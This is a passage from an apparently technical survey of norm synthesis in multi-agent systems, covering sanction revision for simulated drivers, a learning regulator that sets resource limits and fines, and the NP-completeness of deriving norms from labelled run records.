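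4. It uses an estimate of what drivers are willing to pay to choose new sanctions that should have this effect, staying as close as possible to the present ones.

The drivers had different budgets. In one population, every driver had a reason to break a norm with a sanction of 0, half did at a sanction of 1, a quarter at 2, and none at 3. The program could therefore control roughly how many drivers obeyed by changing the sanction. The highest sanction was not always best, because a norm can be ineffective or harmful when everyone obeys it.

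The 12 experiments each had 256 possible combinations of sanctions across two traffic conditions. The most reliable of six methods for step 3 estimated the effect of changing both norms together, and needed about 6 revisions on average to find a satisfactory combination. In the hardest experiment, only 3 of the 256 combinations were satisfactory. Trying combinations at random would take about 64 attempts on average to find one of them. This method took about 12 on average, although one search took 162. In the easier experiments, simpler methods did about as well.

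These results depend on favourable assumptions. The program detected every violation, and it had a correct estimate of the drivers' preferences, which never changed. The evaluation also left out the cost of monitoring. On a real road, each unsuccessful revision would make traffic worse for a time, so even 12 attempts might be too many.

### Learning the rule and the fine

Cheang (2023), in *A Centralized Norm Synthesis and Norm Enforcement Framework*, lets a learning agent set both the rule and the penalty. Five self-interested players share a resource that grows back fastest when half of its maximum is left, and not at all once it is gone. A sixth agent, the regulator, sets a limit on how much a player may take in one step. A player that takes *c* units when the limit is *l* pays a fine of

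(*c* − *l*)(*λ* + 1),

where the regulator also chooses *λ*. If the limit is 400 and *λ* is 1, a player that takes 500 units pays 200 and keeps 300, so it would have done better to take 400. The regulator receives a reward based on how much the players consume, and it learns by trial and error, as they do.

Without a regulator, the players used up the resource almost immediately and consumed 21,252 units on average. With a regulator that revised the rule every 100 steps, they consumed 512,459. The resource could have supplied roughly 750,000 units in the same period if kept at its most productive level, so consumption with the regulator was about two thirds of the maximum.

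Cheang also fixed *λ* at different values and let the regulator learn only the limit:

| Fine setting | Total consumption | Consumption after fines |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0.5 | 324,032 | 229,781 |
| *λ* = 1 | 414,934 | 370,120 |
| *λ* = 2 | 507,438 | 463,129 |
| *λ* = 3 | 531,076 | 524,033 |
| Regulator chooses *λ* | 512,459 | 453,683 |

High fixed fines did about as well as learned ones, given how widely results varied between runs. The benefit of learning therefore came from adjusting the limit to the state of the resource. Players rarely broke the rule when *λ* was 3, so they paid far less in fines than when it was 0.5. Total consumption is the better measure of welfare if the fines go to somebody who can use them, while consumption after fines is better if they disappear.

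The regulator did best when it could react quickly. Total consumption reached 609,520 when it revised the rule every 50 steps, but only 271,586 when it revised the rule every 500 steps. In the 50-step case, total consumption later fell by about a third. As with the ring road, enforcement was easy. The regulator caught every violation and paid nothing for monitoring, and high fines have the fewest drawbacks under those conditions.

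### Finding a norm in recorded behaviour

A designer might also derive the norm itself from records. Suppose the operator has recordings of many runs and has labelled each as good or bad, depending on whether deliveries were on time. The operator then looks for a condition, a target and a deadline that give a norm which every bad run violates and no good run does. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* proves that, for both prohibitions and obligations, deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, like finding a useful social law. Checking a proposed norm against the records is comparatively easy.

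The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a search for a norm. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether one choice of true and false can satisfy every requirement on a list, where each requirement offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". For each requirement, the proof constructs a good run that starts by triggering a prohibition, passes through three states that stand for the options, and ends with what was prohibited. The run avoids a violation only if at least one of the three states counts as the deadline, because the prohibition then ends in time. Choosing the deadline is thus equivalent to choosing which statements are true, so a fast method for finding norms would also solve 3SAT quickly.

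Sometimes no suitable norm exists. If a good run passes through states 1, 2 and 3, and a bad run passes through 1, 1, 2 and 3, no norm of this form can separate them. In the corridor, the bad run might be one where a robot waited one step too long at the entrance. The operator would have to add a clock to the state description to write a rule about waiting.

Finding the smallest change that makes an existing norm fit the records is also NP-complete, so starting from an existing norm does not make the problem easier in general. In practice, a designer can search for a norm that fits most of the runs, or consider only short and simple norms.

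A norm that fits the records perfectly may still fail once the institution enforces it, because the agents will change their behavior in response. Suppose deliveries were late only on days when robots carried double loads through the corridor. A ban on double loads would separate the good days from the bad ones, but robots that obeyed it would have to make twice as many trips, which could make the corridor more crowded.
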